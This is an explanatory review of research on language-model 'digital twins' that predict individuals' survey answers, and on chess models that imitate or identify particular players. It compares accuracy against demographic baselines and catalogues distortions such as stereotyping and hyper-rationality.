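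An earlier version of the test, with GPT-4o and 100 participants, has more points on the curve.

| Share of the interview kept | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| 100% | 64.0% |
| 80% | 64.1% |
| 60% | 63.5% |
| 40% | 64.3% |
| 20% | 62.0% |

Accuracy did not clearly fall until four-fifths of the material was gone. The researchers suspect that once the model has the relevant information about a person, further details rarely change its predictions.

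A random fifth of a long interview differs from a short interview, however, because the deleted pairs came from all parts of the conversation and the rest still touched on work, health, religion, money and politics. The first 24 minutes would have been much less varied. If every question used its full time limit, they would end while the participant was describing their neighbourhood, before any mention of voting. But a 24-minute interview designed to cover the most informative subjects might do better than a random fifth. The study did not test either kind of 24-minute interview.

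The choice of topics may also explain why the self-descriptions were so little use. Participants wrote a short paragraph introducing themselves as they might to a stranger. In the paper's example, a 20-year-old New Yorker mentions family, friends, travel, restaurants and a love of nature. These details are little help in predicting the person's views on gun laws or confidence in banks.

### Facts and manner of speaking

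To separate what a person says in an interview from how they say it, the researchers had GPT-4o turn each transcript into bullet points of facts such as the person's home town, number of siblings and marital history. Predictions from these summaries were 68.7% accurate, and their gain over predictions from demographics was 91% of the gain from the full interview.

The summaries removed most of the participant's wording, so wording can't have contributed much. The multiple-choice survey answers were as useful as the interview even though they don't show how someone talks, which supports the same conclusion. A model apparently doesn't need a person's manner of speaking to answer questionnaires for them, though it does need it to write their emails.

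Compressing the interview into an embedding worked badly. Another version of the classifier, given the averaged embedding of each transcript reduced to 128 numbers, scored 61.6%, while the same kind of classifier given only the five demographic facts scored 62.1%. Averaging probably obscures facts such as a lost job, which may appear in only one sentence of a two-hour interview, whereas timbre is present throughout a recording.

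### Retrieval and inference

Park and colleagues distinguish two ways a model can get the right answer from a transcript. In retrieval, the participant has already given the answer while talking about something else. For example, a participant asked about their health might say they are too ill to work, which also answers a survey question about employment. In inference, the model has to combine what the participant said with general knowledge. If the participant said they were a full-time student, for example, the model can infer that they probably have no supervisor at work.

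Claude Opus read the whole transcript for each of 200 participants and judged whether it stated or implied the answer to each of the 150 questions. The transcripts stated the answers to 10.5% of the questions and implied the answers to another 31%. They stated or implied about 70% of the answers about facts and self-descriptions, compared with about 25% of those about political and moral attitudes. Predictions were also more accurate for facts and self-descriptions than for these attitudes.

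Some of these inferences are much safer than others. A participant who says "I usually vote in every election" very likely voted in 2016. The model had to infer another participant's view of the death penalty from their description of themselves as "very liberal or progressive". The demographic prompt allows nearly the same inference, because it already includes the person's ideology.

The interview still beat demographics by 5 points on questions whose answers the transcript neither stated nor clearly implied, so retrieval and inference don't account for all of the gain. Many weak clues may together make one answer more likely. Some questions may be mislabeled, though, because the model that made the predictions also judged what the transcripts implied.

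### Personality scores

The personality questionnaire measures the Big Five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. When predicting a trait from survey answers, the researchers withheld every question about that trait.

| Material | Correlation within a person | Average error on a 1–5 scale |
|---|---|---|
| Demographics | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| Self-description | 0.75 | 0.63 |
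| Survey answers | 0.82 | 0.49 |
| Interview | 0.83 | 0.57 |
| Interview and survey answers | 0.86 | 0.47 |
| Participant's retest | 0.95 | 0.30 |

The correlations make every method look good because they are calculated across the five traits within one person. When calculated across people, the average correlation was only 0.56 for the interview and 0.86 for the retest.

Predicting the sample average for everyone gives an error of 0.65, the same as predicting from demographics. Using the combined data reduces the error to 0.47, about halfway to the error expected from the participants' own inconsistency.

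Predictions from the interview were as good as those from the survey answers at identifying which of a person's traits were highest, but they exaggerated the differences between traits. The survey answers included the person's ratings on the other four traits, which probably helped by showing whether the person tended to choose extreme or moderate ratings.

### Simulated people are too predictable

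Simulations can get most of each person's answers right and still make the group look more uniform and more partisan than it is. Park and colleagues measured eight such distortions.

| Measure | Demographics | Interview and survey | Real participants | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error in the average answer to a question (standard deviations) | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0 | 50% |
| Spread of answers, relative to participants | 0.70 | 0.87 | 1 | 57% |
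| Distance from the real distribution of answers (answer options) | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0 | 49% |
| Strength of correlation between pairs of questions | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 60% |
| Share of variation along a single dimension | 43% | 24% | 14% | 64% |
| Strength of correlation between attitudes and ideology | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.26 | 60% |
| Size of experimental effects, relative to participants | 8.2 | 4.9 | 1 | 46% |
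| Excess of profit-maximising choices in economic games | 0.042 | 0.043 | 0.013 | −4% |

The median reduction was 53.5%. Fine-tuning on other participants' data raised it to 69%, but neither approach made the simulations' play in the games less "hyper-rational".

For emulating an individual, the correlation with ideology is perhaps the most important of these measures. Real people often hold a few views that don't fit their politics. A simulation of a conservative is more likely to give the conservative answer every time, and so to miss some of the opinions that distinguish that person from other conservatives.

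Part of this is unavoidable for any system that always gives its best guess, because it leaves out a person's occasional departures from their usual answer. The conventional classifier had the same problem, with a spread of 0.85 and correlations between questions 1.45 times as strong as the real ones. The combined simulations had a similar spread, but their correlations were 1.74 times as strong as the real ones, so the language model adds some distortion of its own. The combined simulations repeated 95% of their GSS answers when run a second time, while the participants repeated 80% of theirs.

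The exaggeration was most extreme in one experiment. Participants imagined working as a typist, with either a strong or a weak bargaining position, and chose whether to offer a possible client a free sample. Bargaining position modestly affected real participants' choices. Among simulations built from demographics, all 513 in one group chose the same option, and only 1 of 539 in the other group chose it.

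### Other people, later years and real behaviour

All the interviews were in English, and all the participants lived in the United States. Only 2.3% of participants had not finished high school, against a target of 10.6%. Language models' training data presumably contains less about public opinion in many other countries, so their prior would be weaker there and the same interview might lead to worse predictions.

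The main results also leave out people who did not return for the second round. Park and colleagues simulated 415 of them separately, and simulations using the combined data predicted 68.3% of their answers, compared with 72.8% for those who returned. Predictions from demographics were worse by a similar amount, so the gain from personal data was almost the same. The absolute scores may still overstate accuracy for people less willing to sit through long surveys.

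Two weeks is too short to show how quickly an interview goes out of date. Someone may change jobs, divorce or lose their faith in the years after the interview, but the model would still answer from the old transcript. Repeating the survey with the same people several years later would show how much accuracy declines and which answers change first.

Nearly everything the model predicted successfully was self-reported. The GSS includes questions about whether a person voted or owns a gun, but nobody checked the answers. The transcripts did not improve predictions of what participants did with real money. The researchers suggest supplementing interviews with records of observed behaviour, such as everyday computer use.

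## Digital twins built from hundreds of survey answers

Park and colleagues found that survey answers were as useful as a two-hour interview for predicting a person's other answers. Peng and colleagues also gave a language model hundreds of survey answers from each participant, but its accuracy barely improved. The two groups asked their digital twins very different questions, which probably explains most of the disagreement.

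### The Twin-2K-500 dataset

Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) describe Twin-2K-500, the public dataset behind these twins, in *Database Report*. They used Prolific, a website for paid research participants, to recruit a sample of Americans that matched the population on age, sex and ethnicity. In early 2025, 2,058 people completed all four waves of the survey. They spent an average of 2.42 hours on it and earned $37 each.

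| Type of question | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Demographics | 14 | Income, religion, party |
| Personality | 279 | Big Five traits, empathy, anxiety |
| Cognitive ability | 85 | Logic puzzles, numeracy, financial literacy |
| Economic preferences | 34 | Risk, patience, sharing money |
| Heuristics and biases | 48 | Classic experiments on errors of judgement |
| Prices | 40 | Whether to buy a product at a given price |

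The fourth wave repeated the last two groups of questions to measure how consistently people answered. Toubia and colleagues also used those 88 questions for the first test of the twins but did not compare the twins with a demographic baseline.

### Nineteen new studies

Peng and colleagues made that comparison on questions nobody had asked before. Between April and June 2025, they invited the same people to 19 new studies, and 1,784 people joined at least one. Researchers from different fields designed the studies, on topics such as sharing news articles, hiring by algorithm, hidden fees, luxury goods and online privacy. The team registered 164 outcomes in advance. They then gave GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, each person's earlier answers and had it fill in the new questionnaires.

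| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| More than 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Nearly 90% of the twins' advantage over random answers came from the model's general knowledge, since a model given no information about the person scored 0.734. The difference between giving the model demographics and giving it the full data was small enough to be chance. The correlation was positive for 157 of the 164 outcomes, so the personal data were slightly informative about almost every outcome. But a correlation of 0.197 accounts for only about 4% of the variation between people.

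A summary one-tenth as long as the full record, with personality scores in place of the individual answers, worked about as well.

Peng and colleagues tested whether the model or the data limited the twins' accuracy by comparing them with XGBoost, a conventional method that they trained on other participants' answers to each question. Even when XGBoost was trained on 650 participants and used everyone's 500 answers, its correlation stayed below 0.29. The twins did about as well as XGBoost trained on 180 people. A better language model might therefore improve on the twins' correlation of 0.197, but the 500 answers seem to contain limited information about these outcomes. A model trained on more people might exceed 0.29, because 650 may be too few to learn how hundreds of answers combine.

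### Five distortions

Peng and colleagues sort the twins' errors into five kinds.

*Insufficient individuation* means that twins are too similar to one another. Their answers varied less than people's did for 154 of the 164 outcomes. With all answers rescaled to run from 0 to 1, a twin's answer differed on average by 0.252 from the answer of the person it was modeled on, but by only 0.175 from the answer of a model given no personal information.

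*Stereotyping* means relying on demographics when better information is available. The full twins' answers were just 0.132 away from those of twins that had only demographic facts. The twin of a religious Republican with unusual tastes, for example, would tend to answer like a typical religious Republican.

*Representation bias* means that twins work better for some groups than for others. They were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views. Some of this difference may arise because some groups answer less consistently than others. Park and colleagues found that participants' consistency with their own earlier answers differed by 3.5 percentage points between education groups.

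*Ideological bias* pushes answers in a consistent direction. The twins were more accepting of hiring by algorithm and more willing to pay taxes to improve healthcare than the people they represented. In the earlier test by Toubia and colleagues, about 45% of participants supported deporting more people who were in the United States illegally, compared with 26% of their twins.

*Hyper-rationality* means that twins are too knowledgeable and too logical. When Toubia and colleagues asked how many African countries belong to the United Nations, 98.8% of the twins gave the correct answer, 54, compared with about 10% of people. They also asked about taking a vaccine with a 5% risk of death against a flu with a 10% risk. About 45% of people refused, but only 4% of the twins did.

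Twins sometimes do reproduce a human bias when the experiment is famous. Peng and colleagues found that their twins tended to stick with the default option in a classic experiment but not in a new one. The model's training data probably included descriptions of the classic experiment.

The evidence for insufficient individuation and stereotyping is weaker than it looks, because even a perfect predictor would show some of the same signs. Rescale people's answers so that their variance is 1, and suppose that the best possible predictor from the available data has a correlation of $r$ with those answers. Its average squared distances are then

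$$\text{from the average answer}=r^2,\qquad \text{from the person's own answer}=1-r^2$$

When $r$ is below about 0.71, the best predictor is closer to the average answer than to the person's own. If $r$ is 0.2, the distances are 0.04 and 0.96. A twin with little relevant information should therefore stay close to the generic answer, and its closeness doesn't prove that the model ignored the person. This argument doesn't apply to ideological bias or hyper-rationality, where the twins are wrong in a consistent direction.

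### Twins are too predictable from a few attributes

Language models also give too much weight to the facts they receive. *Answering the persona, not the person* (Suchecki and Florès, 2026) used Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini to simulate 14,000 respondents to the European Social Survey, 500 from each of 28 countries. The models received 31 of each respondent's attributes: their country, nine facts such as age and health, and ratings of 21 personal values such as caring for nature or following traditions. They then answered 15 questions on subjects such as trust, immigration and climate change.

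The researchers used the same 31 attributes to predict the real and the simulated answers by regression. The share of variance that the regression predicts, $R^2$, would be high for any system that gives everyone with the same profile the same answer. They therefore also calculated

$$\text{profile variance}=R^2\times\frac{\text{variance of the simulated answers}}{\text{variance of the real answers}}$$

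This measures how much the attributes move the simulated answers, on the scale of real people's answers.

| Average over 15 questions | Real people | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of own variance predicted ($R^2$) | 0.192 | 0.695 | 0.731 |
| Profile variance | 0.192 | 0.617 | 0.468 |
| Correlation with the matched person | – | 0.28 | 0.26 |

If a model gave the average answer of real people with each profile, its profile variance would be about 0.192. Gemini's was 3.2 times as high, and GPT-5-mini's was 2.4 times as high. Suchecki and Florès call this over-determination. For example, people who value nature may worry somewhat more about climate change on average, though many of them don't worry much. A model that over-determines its answers portrays nearly all of them as worried.

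The models also drew on few attributes at a time, usually favouring the one closest in meaning to the question. When Suchecki and Florès hid the three most influential attributes for each question from GPT-5-mini, about half of the profile variance disappeared. Asking the model the same question again didn't restore the individual differences it missed, because its answers varied between runs only 12% as much as real people's answers varied beyond what their attributes could predict.

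The attributes contained more information than the models used. The regression's estimates had a correlation of 0.44 with real individuals' answers, compared with 0.28 for Gemini, although the regression had the advantage of learning from thousands of other people's answers. The problem also appears outside Europe. Suchecki and Florès cite an analysis of Global Preference Survey data from 67,201 people in 74 countries, in which models' answers matched individuals' answers only modestly.

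Suchecki and Florès suspect that adding detail to a profile could make the answers more predictable without making them more like the person's. That may be true of some kinds of detail, but the simulations by Park and colleagues became less stereotyped when they included an interview and survey answers.

### Adding answers a few hundred at a time

*Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) provides the most detailed measurements of how a digital twin's performance changes with the number of survey answers it is given. The researchers built twins of 500 people from the Socio-Economic Panel, which has surveyed German households since 1984. They started each twin with 38 demographic answers, then added up to 728 more in four batches of 182. They tested the twins on 183 other questions from the same survey.

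They began with the questions that best separated people, as measured by normalised entropy. For a question with $k$ possible answers, where a share $p_i$ of people give answer $i$, this is

$$H=\frac{-\sum_{i=1}^{k}p_i\log_2 p_i}{\log_2 k}$$

A yes-or-no question that splits people evenly scores 1, and one that 99% of people answer the same way scores 0.08.

Three open-weight models took part. These are the results for Qwen 3, when it received the original questions and answers and reasoned before replying.

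| Answers from the person | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| 38 (demographics) | 0.717 | 0.299 |
| 220 | 0.707 | 0.359 |
| 402 | 0.735 | 0.468 |
| 584 | 0.753 | 0.565 |
| 766 | 0.767 | 0.590 |

Averaged over all models and methods, going from demographics to the full data raised accuracy by 5.2 percentage points and the correlation by 0.219. The first batch of 182 answers did not improve average accuracy, and the next two produced most of the gain. The last batch improved accuracy by about one point and hardly changed the correlation. Kinzinger and Hartmann describe this as a curve of diminishing returns, but that fits only the later part of the curve. The extra answers helped most on questions that a model without personal information answered badly.

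Adding the high-entropy questions first worked no better than adding questions in random order. Entropy measures only how much people's answers vary. A question that asked everyone to toss a coin and report the result would have almost the highest possible entropy but no predictive value.

The relevance of a person's answers seems to matter more than their number. Zhang and Ma had models predict answers to a personality questionnaire from different selections of a person's other answers. The selection most closely related to the Big Five traits worked nearly as well as the full set, and occasionally better. Demographics alone gave lower correlations.

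There is much less evidence on longer samples of writing. Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, gave four models the Facebook posts of 125 people, averaging 867 words per person, and asked them to complete a 60-item personality questionnaire as each person would. The posts helped with some traits. When GPT-4 answered one item at a time, the posts reduced its average error for openness from 0.58 to 0.50 on a five-point scale. In other cases, models did as well or better without the posts.

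Di Cursi and colleagues tested the effect of length by giving GPT-4 increasingly long portions of the six longest texts. They also gave all four models portions of a single text. Errors rose and fell without any steady improvement. But six people are too few to establish an average trend, and these models are years old. The three models other than GPT-4 were also small, and one stopped giving valid answers when texts exceeded about 3,500 words. The result is a reason not to assume that more text always helps, but it can't show how much text a current model could use.

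### Why one study found a clear gain and the other did not

Several differences between the two studies could explain their results.

| | Park and colleagues | Peng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Personal data | Interview, survey answers or both | More than 500 survey answers |
| Questions predicted | 150 from the General Social Survey (GSS) | 164 outcomes from 19 new studies |
| Main model | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-4.1 |
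| Scoring | Exact matches | Partial credit for near misses |
| Gain over demographics | 8.9 to 12.4 points | 0.2 points |

The interview can't be the main reason, because Park and colleagues got almost the same accuracy from survey answers alone. The model is also unlikely to be the reason. Park and colleagues had already found a gain of about nine points with GPT-4o, which is older than GPT-4.1. Peng and colleagues tried GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and a version of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on Twin-2K-500, but their best overall results came from the ordinary GPT-4.1 with its randomness turned off, and its correlation was still only 0.232. Zhang and Ma repeated the original Twin-2K-500 test with several other models, some from 2026, and accuracy stayed at or below about 72%. Neither group has reported results for Claude Opus 5.5 on the 19 new studies, so the model could still account for a small part of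 the difference.

Partial credit can't be the whole explanation. It makes scores look more alike, but Kinzinger and Hartmann also gave partial credit on numerical and ordered scales, and they still found a clear gain from adding personal data.

The most convincing explanation is how closely the personal data relate to the questions. Park and colleagues used survey answers that included opinions on subjects close to the one being predicted, and in their earlier test, withholding those related answers removed much of the benefit. Kinzinger and Hartmann chose their test questions at random from one survey, so a twin asked about a person's housing or job would often have that person's other answers on the same subject. Peng and colleagues had to use personality scales and logic puzzles to predict reactions to things such as a particular news article.

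The survey answers that Park and colleagues collected were more informative about the questions they wanted to predict than the answers in the 19 new studies were. The conventional methods support this explanation because they don't depend on a language model's ability to imitate people. The classifier trained on GSS answers did far better than always choosing the most common answer, while XGBoost found much weaker relationships in the new studies.

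Accuracy probably also depends on the kind of outcome being predicted. Facts about a person's life and stable self-descriptions are easier to infer from other answers than a first reaction to an unfamiliar scenario. The simulations that did well on the GSS were no better than demographics at predicting choices in economic games. But the games also differed in subject from most of the personal data, so we can't tell from this comparison whether the weaker result came from the kind of outcome or from how relevant the data was.

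Park and colleagues also repeated some of the tests for distortion on 200 of their own participants. They compared each simulation's GSS answers with the participant's answers and with those of a generic simulation that had no information about the participant.

| Simulation built from | Agreement with the person | Agreement with the generic simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Demographics | 61% | 75% |
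| Interview and survey answers | 73% | 64% |

The demographic simulations were closer to the generic answer than to the person, as Peng and colleagues had found for their twins. Simulations built from the interview and survey answers were closer to the person. They also agreed with the person 3.6 points more often than with a simulation built from demographics. The gaps in accuracy between education groups and between income groups shrank, and there was almost no political lean.

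These tests used GSS questions, so they don't overturn the results of the 19 new studies. They do show that a language model can depart from the generic answer in the right direction when the personal data are relevant. Giving the 19 studies to the interviewees would be a much more direct test, because the same twins could then answer both sets of questions.

### When twins can replace respondents

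Companies already sell simulated respondents as a cheaper alternative to surveys. Whether twins can replace people depends on what the survey is for, and twins that do well at one task may do poorly at another.

If the goal is to estimate a group average, a twin doesn't need to match the person it is modeled on. In the 19 new studies, the twins' average answer was typically 0.352 standard deviations from the human average. Peng and colleagues calculate that this is about as accurate as asking ten randomly chosen people. By similar arithmetic, the error of 0.16 that Park and colleagues report for their richest prompts is comparable to asking about 40 people. Adding more twins wouldn't help much because they share the same biases, whereas surveying more real people improves accuracy.

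Predicting one person's answer is much harder. In *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, Wang and colleagues examined 12 experiments in Twin-2K-500. One tested framing, the tendency to take more risks when a choice is described in terms of losses. The effect was 0.76 standard deviations in people and 0.94 in their twins. But among people who saw the same version of the question, the correlation between their answers and their twins' was 0.003, so the twins reproduced the experiment's result but were no use for predicting who would choose the risky option.

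Another possibility is to use twins to make up for missing respondents. Suppose a researcher planned to survey 1,000 people but reached only 900. A method called prediction-powered inference uses the 900 to measure the twins' average error, then applies that correction to twins of people who did not take part. This removes the twins' overall bias, but it makes the estimate more precise only if the twins can also tell individuals apart. With $n$ human respondents, $N$ additional twins and a correlation of $\rho$ between people and their twins, the variance of an estimated average falls by at most

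$$\frac{\rho^2}{1+n/N}$$

As the number of additional twins grows, the share of respondents they can replace approaches $\rho^2$, the square of the correlation. Replacing a tenth of the respondents therefore requires $\rho^2$ to exceed 0.1, which means a correlation of at least 0.32.

| Correlation between people and their twins | Largest share of respondents the twins could replace |
|---|---|
| 0.20 | 4% |
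| 0.32 | 10% |
| 0.59 | 35% |

Wang and colleagues found that the highest correlation in the 12 experiments was 0.26 and the median was 0.028. They simulated a 10% shortfall in respondents 500 times for each experiment, and the twins never made up for the shortfall at the studies' actual sample sizes. They then tried an easier case, in which Democrats and Republicans estimated how negatively the other party viewed them. A respondent's party was directly relevant to this question, and the models included the newer GPT-5.4. The best result was a 6.9% reduction in variance, equivalent to about 7% more respondents.

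Kinzinger and Hartmann's digital twins reached a correlation of 0.59, so twins might replace a substantial share of respondents when a new question closely resembles ones people have already answered. But 0.59 is an average over many questions. The correlation for a new question could be much lower, and a researcher would still need answers from real people to find out.

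## Predicting a person's recorded decisions

Most digital twins predict what people will say, but online chess allows a test of predictions about what they will do, because chess websites store every position and the move the player made. With 20 games by one person, a model can predict that person's moves slightly better than a model of typical players at the same level. Software can identify the player from the same 20 games far more reliably than a model can predict their moves. Choices about real money have been harder to predict, and giving a model a two-hour interview with the person has not helped.

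### From typical players to particular ones

*Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) describes Maia, a chess network that predicts the move a human will play instead of the best move. Each of its nine versions was trained on games from one skill band on Lichess, a free chess website. The usual score is move-matching accuracy, the share of positions in which the model's first choice is the move the player made. The tests leave out each player's first five moves, which are often memorised, and moves made with less than 30 seconds left on the clock.

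McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess*, fine-tuned a separate copy of Maia for each of several hundred people who had played at least 20,000 games. Accuracy rose by more than four percentage points on average, with better predictions of both good moves and blunders. Copies fine-tuned on only 1,000 games did worse than ordinary Maia, and improvements appeared only from about 5,000 games. Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Imitate with Less*, estimate that 5,000 games take about 1,000 hours to play, and that fewer than 1% of Lichess players have played that many.

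### How Maia4All learns a player from 20 games

Tang and colleagues' own system, Maia4All, can use as few as 20 games, which is about 800 decisions or four hours of play. It works in four steps.

1. **Population model.** The system starts from Maia-2, a single network that predicts moves from the position and the player's level. Each of 11 levels has its own embedding of 128 numbers.
2. **Enrichment.** The researchers pick the 100 most active players at each level as prototypes and give each one a personal embedding, which starts as a copy of the embedding for that level. They then train the network and the 1,100 embeddings together on up to 2,500 games per prototype. The network learns to respond to differences between individuals as well as between levels.
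3. **Matching.** A second network reads the new player's games and estimates which prototypes play most like them. A weighted average of the closest prototypes' embeddings becomes the new player's starting embedding.
4. **Fitting.** The main network stays fixed, and training adjusts only the new player's 128 numbers until the model gives a higher probability to the moves that player made.

The last step resembles fitting personal weights to shared features, as in the reward models of Barreto and colleagues. Matching comes first because choosing among 1,100 known players is easier than predicting moves, and the match gives the fitting step a better starting point.

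Tang and colleagues tested the system on 110 new players, with 2,048 positions from each. They also left out steps to measure what each one contributes when the system has 20 games.

| Method | Move-matching accuracy |
|---|---|
| Maia-2, with no personal data | 51.46% |
| Fitting only | 51.89% |
| Enrichment and fitting | 52.49% |
| Enrichment, matching and fitting | 53.22% |

Fitting an embedding without the other steps gains less than half a point. Most of the improvement therefore depends on what the system has learned from the prototypes, who together supplied up to 2.75 million games. Their variety matters too, because accuracy fell when the researchers chose them all from one skill level, whether weak, middling or strong.

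The first 20 games from the new player provided 80% of the accuracy gained from 500. Accuracy was 53.34% with 50 games, 53.48% with 200 and 53.65% with 500. Keeping the main network fixed helps when data are scarce. Adjusting the whole network lowered accuracy to 52.97% with 20 games but raised it to 53.95% with 500.

Tang and colleagues call their method, Maia4All, 250 times more data-efficient than its predecessor. That figure compares 20 games with the 5,000 at which the older method starts to help. It does not mean that 20 games produce an equally good model. The older method gained more than four points for people with at least 20,000 games, over twice what Maia4All gains from 20. This comparison is rough because the players and starting models were different, but a long record still seems to contain useful information missing from a short one.

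The researchers also tried the same steps on prose, with 100 well-represented authors from Project Gutenberg, a library of free e-books, as prototypes. For each of 30 less familiar authors, they fitted an embedding to 2,000 tokens of text and measured how well the model predicted more of that author's writing. Enrichment and matching improved the predictions for 22 of the 30, compared with fitting an embedding using the original language model. The average improvement was under 2%, and no reader or authorship software judged any imitations.

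### What a gain of two points is worth

The test includes about 40 of a player's moves from each game, so a gain of 1.76 percentage points means about two more correct predictions every three games. That is a small improvement on a model that already predicts half the moves correctly with no information about the player except their level.

The probabilities improved slightly more than the accuracy suggests. Perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about the player's actual move, fell from 4.53 to 4.30, equivalent to choosing among about 4.3 equally likely moves instead of 4.5. The highest possible accuracy is well below 100%, because the same player may choose differently when a position comes up again. Tang and colleagues don't measure this maximum, so, unlike with survey answers, we can't calculate how much of the possible improvement their system achieved.

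A human opponent would probably not notice two extra matching moves in three games. People trying to identify the player behind an anonymous account often go by its openings, which the accuracy test mostly leaves out. A program that copied someone's favourite openings and then played like anyone else at that level might therefore convince many opponents, although it would be no better than Maia-2 at predicting that person's later moves.

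Population models are also improving. *Chessformer* (2026) introduces Maia-3, which *Amadeus* (Hanna, 2026) reports matches 57.1% of human moves. The test positions were different, so this score can't be compared directly with Maia4All's. With a better model of typical players, adding an individual's own games could improve predictions less.

### Accuracy favours predictable imitations

As with survey answers, a model scores best on accuracy by always predicting a person's most common choice. If a player castles in 60% of similar positions and advances a pawn in the rest, a model that always castles will match 60% of the moves, while one that varies its moves as the player does will match only 52%, even though it imitates the player better. Perplexity doesn't have this flaw, because a model does best on it by giving the two moves probabilities of 60% and 40%.

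Sogliuzzo, Rautureau and Piette (2026), in *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors*, criticise move accuracy for this reason and propose comparing the whole spread of a player's moves with the model's. They describe each move by the board before and after it, compress that description to two numbers, and count how many moves land in each cell of a 15 × 15 grid. If $P$ is the player's distribution over the cells and $Q$ is the model's, the Jensen–Shannon divergence between them is

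$$\text{JSD}(P,Q)=\tfrac12\sum_i P_i\log_2\frac{P_i}{M_i}+\tfrac12\sum_i Q_i\log_2\frac{Q_i}{M_i},\qquad M_i=\frac{P_i+Q_i}{2}$$

It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. The researchers tested three models on 16 leading players, including Fischer and Kasparov.

| Compared with the player's earlier games | Move accuracy | Divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Maia-2 | 45.0% | 0.159 |
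| Maia-2 with a fitted embedding | 45.5% | 0.141 |
| The same, looking ahead before each move | 26.3% | 0.101 |
| The player's own other games | – | 0.046 |

Searching ahead made the model much worse at predicting individual moves but brought its spread of moves closer to the player's. This is evidence that the two scores measure different things, but it doesn't show that the third model is the best imitation. Sogliuzzo and colleagues warn that searching ahead and compressing the positions may simply smooth the distribution. They also had the first two models always play their most likely move, which artificially narrows their spread of moves. Sampling moves from the models' probabilities might have reduced the divergence without any search. A divergence of 0.101 is still large, equal to that between the two most similar players in the study.

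Hanna compared whole games instead. He modelled eight elite players, including Magnus Carlsen and Hikaru Nakamura, using only their games against opponents outside this group. He then had the models play one another and compared those games with 1,609 real games between the same players. One method of personalising the models made their openings more realistic, reducing the distance between simulated and real openings from 0.555 to 0.437 on a scale from 0 to 1. Because the samples of real games were small, even perfect models would have had distances of 0.38 and 0.32, so the part due to the models fell from about 0.17 to 0.12. This method did not make the balance of wins, draws and losses more realistic. Another method did, but it barely improved the openings.

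### Recognising a player is easier than imitating one

*Detecting Individual Decision-Making Style* (McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues, 2022) adapted speaker-verification software to chess. Its network turns each game into an embedding and averages the embeddings for each player. To identify an unknown player, it compares 100 of their games with 100 known games from each candidate.

| Candidates | Moves used | Correctly identified |
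|---|---|---|
| 2,844 amateurs | Whole games | 98% |
| 2,844 amateurs | From move 15 | 86% |
| 41,184 amateurs | From move 15 | 54% |
| 2,157 top-ranked players | From move 15 | 31% |

Accuracy rose steeply with the first few games and began to level off at around 50. The network did as well on people whose games it had never seen as on those in its training data. A simple count of each player's first few moves identified 93% of the amateurs, so much of the 98% probably comes from memorised openings. The score for top players may be low because the network had trained only on amateurs and because, as *Mixture of Masters* (2026) notes, strong players' choices are more alike. Recognition was also much worse when the training data included only a few hundred players.

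Maia4All's matching network needs even less data to identify a player. It picked the right player out of 1,100 with 89% accuracy from about 20 games, although the 1,100 were apparently prototype players it had trained on. Twenty games improve the prediction of a player's moves by only 1.76 points.

Recognition is easier because it can add up very weak evidence from many moves. Hanna's results show how this works. For all eight players, the model fitted to the right person gave their moves a higher probability than the models of the other seven. With one of the two methods, its average advantage over a wrong player's model was 0.0044 in log-probability, so it made each actual move only about 0.4% more likely. Over 4,000 moves, or about 100 games, that advantage multiplies to

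$$e^{0.0044\times 4000}\approx 4\times10^{7}$$

The evidence favours the right player by tens of millions to one, even though the model's next prediction is hardly better than before. The model's advantage over a generic model of elite players was similarly small, at 0.007 for one method and 0.009 for the other.

The fact that someone is recognisable is therefore poor evidence that a model can imitate them. A network trained for recognition may not be able to choose a move at all, and models that imitate well are not necessarily the best at recognition. Given only the moves from move 15 onwards, the personal versions of Maia identified 55% of 400 players, while the recognition network identified 95%.

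### Choices with money at stake

The participants interviewed by Park and colleagues played five economic games in which they had to choose between their own interests and someone else's, and could earn a bonus of up to $10. In the dictator game, a player decides how much money to share with somebody who has no say. In the trust game, one player decides how much to send and another decides how much to return. Participants played both roles, which count as two of the five games. In the fourth game, players decide whether to contribute to a common pot, and in the fifth, whether to cooperate with a partner.

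The researchers converted every choice to a scale from 0 to 1 and measured the average error of each prediction.

| Prediction based on | Average error |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.39 |
| Interview and survey answers | 0.29 |
| Survey answers | 0.29 |
| Interview | 0.28 |
| The average choice in the sample | 0.28 |
| Demographics | 0.27 |
| A short self-description | 0.27 |
| Demographics, with a model fine-tuned on other participants | 0.25 |
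| Interview and survey, with a model fine-tuned on other participants | 0.24 |
| The participant's own choices two weeks apart | 0.21 |

The differences among the five simulations without fine-tuning are small enough to be due to chance. None clearly beat predicting the average choice for everyone. The correlation between simulated and real choices was lower in simulations that used interviews or survey answers (0.45 to 0.50) than in the one that used demographics (0.56).

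The fine-tuned models gave nearly everyone the same answer, so their lower error probably reflects a better guess about the typical participant, not knowledge of each one. Such a guess can beat the sample average because the average is not the best single guess under this scoring rule. If 70% of people cooperate (1) and 30% don't (0), predicting 0.7 for everyone gives an average error of 0.42, while predicting 1 gives 0.30.

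Much of the error arose because the simulations were hyper-rational, and richer personal data did not reduce this bias. A player who cared only about money would keep everything in the dictator game, send and return nothing in the trust game, and refuse to contribute or cooperate. Real participants were often more generous than that, while the simulated choices were closer to the profit-maximising ones. Fine-tuning overcorrected and made the models too generous.

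These games are standard textbook examples, so a language model's training data probably included many explanations of the selfish solution. The prompt includes an interview about the participant's family, work and politics, but no record of what that person does with a bonus. The interview may not be enough to shift the model's prior away from the textbook answer.

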